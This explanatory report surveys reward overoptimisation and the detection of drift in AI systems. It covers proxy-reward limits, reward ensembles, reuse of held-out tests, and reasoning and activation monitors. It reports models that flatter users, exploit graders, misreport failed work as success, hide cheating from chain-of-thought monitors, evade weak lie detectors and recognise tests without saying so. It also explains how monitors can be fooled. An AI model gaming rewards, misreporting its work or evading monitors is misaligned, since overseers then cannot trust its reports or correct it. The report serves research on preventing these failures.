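Deciding what to prove remains difficult. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp reached much the same conclusion. Mathematicians have this problem too. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it does not exclude zero. Longer statements are harder to check. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on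 about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups.

If proofs become easier to produce, omissions from a specification could become more dangerous. Once proof checks block every change that violates the specification, an optimiser can raise its score only by improving the program or by sacrificing something the specification omits. When the optimiser is only tuning speed, requiring the same output as the reviewed version removes much of this risk. New features have no earlier version to match, so someone still has to specify the new behaviour before an agent starts optimising.

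## Trials of limits on how far a proxy is optimised

When a specification leaves out part of the true objective, developers can limit how far they optimise the proxy without having to improve it. To do this, they need to know something else in advance, such as how wrong the proxy could be or what ordinary behaviour looks like.

### Why the path turns harmful

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes each policy a point, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Because the return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the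 two rewards differ, and if the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

Suppose that in half the messages a chatbot receives, the user asks for a fact, and the chatbot either looks it up or guesses. In the other half, the user shares a draft, and the chatbot either flatters the user or gives honest criticism. Let x be the share of facts it looks up and y the share of drafts it flatters. Each policy is a point in a square, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. The proxy is the average user rating, 2x + y, and the true value is 2x − y. The proxy rises fastest going two steps right for each step up, while the true value rises fastest going two steps right for each step down. These directions are about 53 degrees apart.

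| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, choosing at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Path reaches the right-hand side | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Path reaches the top right corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The path first follows the proxy's direction, and both the proxy value and the true value rise. At the right-hand side, the chatbot already looks up every fact, so it can raise its rating only by flattering more people. The path then turns and goes up that side, and the true value falls.

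Larger problems have many more dimensions and sides. If the angle is under 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the first stretch of the path always raises the true return. Each side the path then reaches forces a turn, after which the true return may fall. The turns also take the path further from the proxy's direction, so harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

### A rule for stopping in time

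The designer doesn't know the true direction but supplies an upper limit θ on its angle from the proxy's direction. As long as the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, it is within 90° of every true direction the designer considers possible, so it can't lower any of those returns. Training therefore stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

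The left side is the gain in proxy return J₁ per unit of distance between the points η. The term ‖MR₁‖ on the right is the fastest possible gain. In the chatbot example, the fastest gain is 2.24 and the gain along the right-hand edge is 1. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 1.79, so training stops when it reaches that edge, where the true value is highest. If a designer wrongly set θ to 20°, the threshold would be 0.76 and training would continue to the corner.

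Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case true return of any point on the path, provided that the rate of proxy gain never increases. If the rate does increase, the rule may stop at a poorer point, but it still prevents the true return from falling.

In their simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it also gave up true reward. The average loss ranged from 10% in randomly generated environments, where the median was only about 0.1%, to 44% on grids with a cliff. Without the rule, the true return fell in only about a fifth of the runs. The researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall matters more than good performance.

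### Can anyone supply the angle?

When Karwowski and colleagues published a plainer account online, John Wentworth objected in a comment that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. He argued that maximising a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε loses at most 2ε of the true objective, and that the serious failures come from proxies that are accurate in familiar cases and completely wrong in new ones. One of the researchers replied that their angle gives equal weight to all situations and actions, not just common ones, so a proxy that looks accurate on ordinary behaviour may still have a large angle. This answers the objection in theory, but it means that tests on ordinary behaviour can't establish θ. The researcher also conceded that many of the numbers the method requires are hard to approximate.

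Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game, training on a proxy that rewards moving right at first makes the player more likely to fall into a pit, so a sufficiently cautious rule would stop before the player learned to jump. A reply pointed out that a limit on the angle excludes true rewards as perverse as one for falling into pits. That is correct, but the rule's usefulness then depends entirely on the limit. A third commenter doubted that training a language model follows anything like the steepest path through this space.

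### KL penalties and budgets

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty, which means that they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where U is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Alternatively, they set a budget for the divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it. Either way, the aim is to keep the policy close to the kind of answers people rated, where the reward model should be most accurate.

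The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The developer has to choose β without knowing where the true objective peaks, and the gold-model experiments showed that this point varies between models.

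A small KL divergence is not always safe. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, so a policy can make some answers thousands of times more likely while adding little to the divergence, if those answers remain rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail for this reason when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail.

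For example, suppose the starting policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t², and the very high scores are all errors. The average score is 2. A new policy raises the probability of scores above t to 10/t and otherwise keeps the relative odds the same.

| Threshold t | Answers scoring above t | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00002 |

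In every row the average score is about 22, but at least 99% of answers come from the old range, so true quality hardly changes. A number larger than 10 would raise the average score further, and a high enough t would still make the divergence arbitrarily small. If the chance of a score above t were instead e^(−t), the same change at t = 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 10.

When the errors are independent of quality and have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light tails, which is slightly too broad. With an exponential tail and a small penalty weight β, the penalised score may have no maximum. The result can also fail when errors depend on quality. For example, if errors are large for answers of middling quality and zero for all others, extreme scores come almost entirely from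 middling answers, and true quality stops improving.

The researchers tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for text with an extreme score. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its answers would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points, so they found no sign of the catastrophe in these models, though a stronger search might. Developers can rule out the catastrophe by capping the reward, but this can create a new error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one.

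### Limiting the states a policy visits

In long tasks, small changes to each action can add up. Suppose a robot steps left or right with equal probability, and training raises the probability of stepping right to 0.55. The divergence is 0.005 per step. But after 1,000 steps, the original robot is usually within about 60 steps of its start, while the new one is 100 steps to the right on average. *Correlated Proxies* describes a similar problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where giving slightly less insulin each time moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

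Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore limit the change in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They measure this change by the χ² divergence, which is the average factor by which the state-action pairs the policy visits have become more common, minus 1. For the heavy-tailed example above, this divergence is about 100 in every row of the table, so limiting it would block changes that a KL limit allows. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence would still have this weakness if applied to states.

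If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and each gain is in units of the corresponding reward's standard deviation there, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With r = 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. With r = 0.4 and the same χ² and proxy gain, the bound is slightly below zero, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. The developer has to know r, but only for the base policy. If the base policy is the version that passed review, the reviewers could estimate r by judging a sample of its behaviour.

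The researchers tested the method on four control tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is to reduce total travel time. With no limit, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic moved faster. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits the political damage caused by restrictions, and in the insulin task it prioritises saving money. In the tomato task, it rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

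| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The state-based limit did better than the action-based limit in all four tasks, most clearly for insulin, where the action-based limit brought no improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic task, the state-based limit captured only about a ninth of the possible gain. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

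For a chatbot that writes a single reply, limits on actions and limits on states are the same. In that setting, the χ² limit gave a true reward of 16.94 and the KL limit gave 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Limiting states should help more for agents that take many steps.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the motive with the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings and could cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalise crashes. Taylor's quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those human traders take, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action is in the original distribution.

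No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[c].$$

With q = 1%, expected harm rises by a factor of at most 100. If ordinary trades do $5 of damage on average, the quantiliser's trades do at most $500 on average. If one ordinary trade in a million causes a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's trades does. The increase reaches 100-fold only when all the harm lies in the top 1%. In the first row of the heavy-tailed example, extreme scores became 10,000 times as likely, whereas a 1% quantiliser could make them at most 100 times as likely.

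The bound applies to only one choice, so over 10,000 independent trades the chance of at least one crash could be as high as 63%. The base distribution also has to stay fixed, because if a tuner treats each round's output as the ordinary behaviour for the next, three rounds at 1% can multiply the original harm by a million.

The developer must know that ordinary actions are fairly safe and must also choose q. A poor choice of q can make the method useless. In the earlier ranking, where answers improve steadily except for the top 1%, which are worthless, a 1% quantiliser would pick only worthless answers, while a 10% quantiliser would get an average value of 0.85. The bound also assumes that nobody has tampered with the ordinary actions.

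A similar bound applies to best-of-n sampling, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. True quality still fell in some best-of-n experiments, so a limit on harm does not prevent overoptimisation.

### Asking several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and trust an answer less when the models disagree about it. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 4, and another answer 9, 8 and 1. Worst-case optimisation uses each answer's lowest score, so it prefers the first answer even though the second has a higher average. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

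*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both methods with a gold model. Neither method overoptimised under best-of-n sampling, while plain averaging did when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

Running several large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one model three output layers, each producing its own score, and achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

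Developers can use an ensemble without knowing the size of the proxy's error, but the ensemble's members must make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will all score a long, empty answer too highly. Wolf and colleagues found little benefit from averaging the reward models they had trained in successive rounds. Taking the minimum of the models' scores worked much better when the reward models had 160 million parameters than when they had 70 million.

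### Recent trials with language models

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient, which measures how sharply the proxy reward responds to small changes in the policy's weights. They argue that exploits tend to occur where a small change sharply lowers the reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of some odd brackets, and a slight change would lower that score. A good answer should keep its score under small changes.

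Small Qwen 2.5 models were trained on school mathematics. The proxy was either a rule that checked the answer and its format, or a language model acting as judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model size and proxy | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
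| 1.5 billion, judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty prevented the larger model from getting undeserved high scores from its judge, but it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points when the proxy was an accurate rule. This helps explain why some laboratories have dropped KL penalties for tasks with rule-based rewards.

The gradient penalty did best in all four rows. It also did best on general instruction-following, although Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method for that test and stopped runs early with the help of the same kind of judge that scored the results. They warn that the penalty could favour an exploit if it lies on a broad, flat peak in the reward. A reward model that always prefers longer answers may have such a peak, because small changes to a long answer wouldn't affect its score much.

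In one trial, researchers reset the KL penalty at intervals so that it measured distance from the policy at the latest reset instead of the original policy. This raised one model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% but did not improve another's. Resets are risky if only the original policy passed review. In theory, the best policy after ten resets is the same as with a single penalty a tenth as strong, so the policy can move much further from the reviewed version.

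*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on coding tasks. With no limit, a model exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. A strong KL penalty suppressed the exploits, but accuracy stayed within three points of the initial model's. A more selective penalty, on outputs that the initial model's default persona would rarely produce, suppressed the exploits and kept the accuracy gains from training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also argues that ordinary KL penalties restrict the policy too much, and instead limits changes in the reward model's internal representation of answers.

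### Refreshing the reward model during training

Limits of this kind give up possible gains because the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Developers can instead update the proxy during training. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a way to combine the two approaches, in which developers train up to the stopping point, collect better information about the true reward, and then continue training. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy if the information keeps improving until the angle between the proxy and the true reward shrinks to zero.

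In the four-round experiment described earlier, new comparisons reduced overoptimisation but did not end it, and they cost money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in stages on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This can't help with a kind of answer that appears in none of the comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that a policy and its evaluator can converge on a form of hacking that is harder to see, so outside human judgements remain necessary.

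*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster kind of refresh on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those in the other trials. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty each time, and a third model applies the current penalties to every answer. The system drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it.

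The researchers trained the model on clinical counselling and creative writing and measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced such habits. Retraining the reward model on the known habits was not enough to prevent hacking, and adding the penalties still improved the results.

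Quality still fell from its peak with the penalties, though by less. The method depends on the second model detecting a bad habit from a few answers, which is easier with a repeated word than with subtly wrong advice. Stopping at the peak, without penalties, would have recovered nearly three-quarters of the final difference in both tasks, but a developer would need the outside benchmark during training to know when to stop.

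## Detecting drift when the true objective cannot be observed

Few developers have an outside benchmark that tracks the true objective during training, but most have a record of the original check. They can look for drift by repeating that check on the current version of the system.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose reviewers run an agent on n randomly chosen tasks and it never does anything forbidden. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

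$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is about 1%. An agent that fails on average once in 200 tasks would still have a clean record 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 500 would have one 55% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Noticing a change takes more runs. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the new version averages six failures in 300 runs, but about 15% of the time it has three or fewer, and three is the old version's average. Suppose reviewers want to detect the rise four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs they need of each version is about

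$$n = \frac{(1.64+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.64 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. For 1% and 2%, this is about 1,800.

Reviewers can often use fewer runs. If both versions attempt the same tasks, as the paired agents in *SEABench* did, only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Five disagreements in the same direction are enough to flag a change. If the results are repeatable and the new version fails wherever the old one did, about 670 tasks will usually produce those five. Reviewers can also concentrate on risky tasks. If all the failures occur in one tenth of the tasks, the failure rates there are 10% for the old version and 20% for the new one, and about 155 runs of each are enough. However, reviewers would then miss a new kind of failure in the remaining tasks.

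Gradual drift is very hard to detect by comparing each version with the previous one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 130,000 runs of each version. After ten such increases the rate is 2%, and reviewers can detect the change with 1,800 runs of each if they compare the latest version with the one they originally approved. Testing frequent releases also produces false alarms. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor could, and tested each at the 5% level would get a false alarm about every four days even if there were no drift.

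### Why held-out tests wear out

The optimiser may have adapted the system to the original tests, and if so, passing them again shows little. Held-out tests avoid this problem at first, but whenever developers use the results to choose between versions, they favour versions that happen to suit those tests. After enough choices, the held-out score becomes another proxy objective.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with random data. An analyst tries to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables that are unrelated to it, so no method can be right more than half the time. The analyst measures each variable's correlation with the label in 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, and keeps a variable only if the two correlations have the same sign and each is at least one standard deviation from zero.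 The analyst then adds up 500 of the remaining variables, reversing those with negative correlations, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Accuracy on the held-out data is over 63%, because the same data were used to confirm each choice of variable.

A short calculation explains the figure. With 10,000 examples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of 0.01. About 500 of the 10,000 variables survive by luck, and their held-out correlations average about 0.015 in size. Together they push the total towards the right answer by about 7.6, and the total has a standard deviation of about 22. The push is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, so the total has the right sign 63% of the time. On fresh data there is no push, so the accuracy is 50%. A developer who keeps hundreds of small changes because each seemed to help slightly on the held-out tests could be misled in the same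 way.

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout that limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. Suppose its threshold is 4 percentage points. If a version scores 90% on the visible tests and 88% on the held-out ones, the program returns only the visible score. If the scores are 95% and 60%, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise, perhaps 60.7%, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out. In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false result. However, a gap of three points would usually go unreported, which is a disadvantage for detecting drift.

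The mathematical guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to ask 1,000 questions, up to ten of which may reveal overfitting, and have all the answers accurate to five percentage points with 95% confidence. With the theorem's constants, this requires about 69 million held-out examples. If the developer fixed all 1,000 questions in advance, about 2,100 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 examples, but without any such guarantee. An earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), considers a harder problem in which every question needs an answer. Its efficient method needs an amount of data that grows with the square root of the number of questions, which is close to the best any efficient method can do.

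A simpler precaution is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. If at most two of 99 earlier versions failed, there are only 4,951 possible sequences of results. The chance that the next result is misleading is then at most 4,951 times what it would be with fresh tests. If fresh tests would mislead once in a million times, reused tests would mislead at most about once in 200. This works for occasional audits that nearly every version passes, but much less well for a gate. The four-part gate that Chen and colleagues tested rejected 39% of changes, and at that rate there are more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, far too many for the bound to be useful.

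### Testing the evaluator

A score can also look stable because the evaluator is rewarding the wrong thing. Developers can test for this by changing only an answer's length or how confident it sounds, which should not affect the score. They can also change an important figure in the answer, which should lower the score.

Rewriting answers in a single style can help to explain a rising score. Suppose the reviewed version of a system averages 70 points and the current version averages 80. An independent model rewrites both sets of answers in the same plain style, and the averages become 70 and 71. Nine of the ten points came from presentation, unless the rewriting model corrected mistakes or dropped useful details, so someone would have to check a sample of the rewritten answers. Clear presentation may also be part of what the designers want.

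For some tasks, a program can check whether the work succeeded, which makes it possible to measure the evaluator's errors directly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated customer service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. A language model judge read the record of each run without seeing the result of that comparison. In one run, the booking system rejected a payment because the amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the generic judge passed the run.

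To improve the judge, the researchers showed a model the training cases the judge had got wrong and their true outcomes, then had the model rewrite the judging instructions. They then tested the judges on 62 new runs.

| Judge | Failed runs it passed (of 52) | Successful runs it passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 9 | 2 |
| Generic instructions with four labelled examples | 17 | 3 |
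| Instructions rewritten using true outcomes | 6 | 2 |

Quinn and colleagues describe the fall in false passes from nine to six as roughly half, but it is a third. They concede that the difference in overall agreement with the true outcomes is not statistically significant, and present the fall in false passes as the real benefit. But both comparisons depend on the same three runs, so the evidence for one is no stronger than for the other. If the two judges were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same judge a quarter of the time. On a shopping benchmark, the rewritten instructions reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures.

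The generic judge's overall pass rate shows how an average can mislead anyone watching for drift. The judge passed 18% of the runs, and the true success rate was 16%, so a developer who compared only these averages would have trusted it. But nine of the 11 runs it passed had failed, and the averages were close only because it also rejected eight of the ten successes. If later training taught the agent to write more convincing reports, the pass rate could rise without any increase in successful work. The judge was a small, 7-billion-parameter model, and stronger judges may do much better, but developers should compare individual verdicts with real outcomes before relying on any judge.

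### Monitoring reasoning and internal activity

Monitors check for signs of a problem in how a model reaches its output. Das and colleagues built one that read an agent's written reasoning, and it caught 71% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones.

With those error rates, the number of flags is a poor measure of drift. A rise in harmful outputs from 1% to 2% would raise the share of flagged runs only from 10.6% to 11.2%. Detecting this would take about 32,000 runs of each version, compared with 1,800 for a check that made no errors. The monitor is more useful for choosing which runs people should review. If they review every flagged run, about 2,600 runs of each version are enough, and they read about 280 per version. These figures assume that the monitor flags the same share of harmful outputs from both versions. If optimisation makes harmful behaviour harder to recognise,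 the number of flags could stay the same while the true rate rises.

Written reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic is concerned about this because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state as it works.

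One kind of activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a particular pattern. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it as the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so independent tests would be valuable. A probe is also unlikely to help when the model has no internal signal of cheating, which may be the case for an agent that has learned a bad habit from misleading feedback or whose program has features that don't work together.

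Developers can also look for problems without deciding in advance which pattern to search for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is only a proxy for a truthful description, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

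The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used this technique and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean test runs put no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

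### Whether to train against a monitor

When a monitor detects bad behaviour, developers may want to penalise that behaviour in training. Training against the monitor in this way can make it less informative, because the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour rather than stop it. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reviews the debate over this practice (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning).

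Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. In an OpenAI experiment, a coding model trained this way learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

Neel Nanda argues in a post that all training uses some proxy for good behaviour, and that there is no obvious reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Activations may make some things easier to specify, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also thinks developers could train against one fixed probe and build a new one afterwards for evaluation, but is more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, because the model may then stop representing the behaviour in any form that a probe can read.

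In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen stressed that developers need to keep some detector out of training. If they train only on outputs, they can still check the reasoning, and if they train on reasoning, they can still check the activations. Once they train on the activations too, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda replied that there are many ways to read activations, so other tools may still work when one kind of probe fails.

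Josh Levy objects that the monitor in the OpenAI experiment could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the easiest way to avoid a penalty was to keep cheating and stop mentioning it. An Anthropic experiment partly supports this objection. Researchers rewarded a model for inserting hidden flaws into code without alerting monitors. The model used its reasoning to get around a single monitor of either its output or its reasoning, but its reasoning no longer helped when it faced both.

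The monitor's accuracy may also matter. In an experiment by the research organisation FAR, models trained against a lie detector that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade it, and lied more than 85% of the time. Lying fell below 25% with a detector that caught more than about 80% of lies, a strong KL penalty or a different training method. The monitor from Das and colleagues would be close to the 70% threshold, though a result about lie detectors may not apply to it.

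Developers can also use a monitor only to reject finished models. Matt MacDermott illustrates the difference with a simple calculation. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train against the test and it is easy to fool, the share of aligned models stays at about 10%. If they instead discard every model that fails, the share among the rest is

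$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%.$$

A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise this to 90%. The method requires a lot of extra training, because only 18% of models pass even one test, so developers would have to train between five and six models for each one they kept. If they use each failure to adjust the next attempt, they also gradually begin training against the test, which makes it less reliable, as happens when held-out tests are reused.

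The essay tentatively favours training with several different monitors and keeping others for evaluation. That seems reasonable if the two groups make different mistakes, but keeping a monitor out of training gives little protection if every monitor relies on the same written reasoning.

### What each method catches, misses and costs

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
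| Repeating the original check | More failures of the kinds that reviewers first tested for | Small changes, untested situations and models that recognise the test | Thousands of runs when failures are rare |
| Held-out tests | Behaviour that fits only the visible tests | Requirements missing from the specification | New tests as the old ones wear out |
| Changing form but not substance | Scores that depend on presentation | Mistakes the evaluator makes in any wording | Preparing and checking the altered answers |
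| Comparing a judge with real outcomes | Convincing reports of failed work | Problems in work that nobody can verify | Enough runs with known outcomes |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Plans and risks that the model writes down | Unwritten reasoning and faulty tools | Reviewing false alarms |
| Monitoring activations | Some signals that the model leaves unwritten | Drift that produces no recognisable signal | Access to the model's internals and independent confirmation |

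Switching a shield or a memory on and off can help to locate the cause once one of these methods has found a problem.

Blind comparison is the method most likely to reveal that a system has stopped meeting a requirement nobody wrote down. People who understand the system's purpose judge answers from the reviewed version and the current one without knowing which is which. If they prefer the reviewed version 60% of the time, about 150 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. This method costs more per answer than an automatic judge, and the reviewers need time to check the answers, because in a quick comparison they may prefer one that is flattering or confidently wrong.
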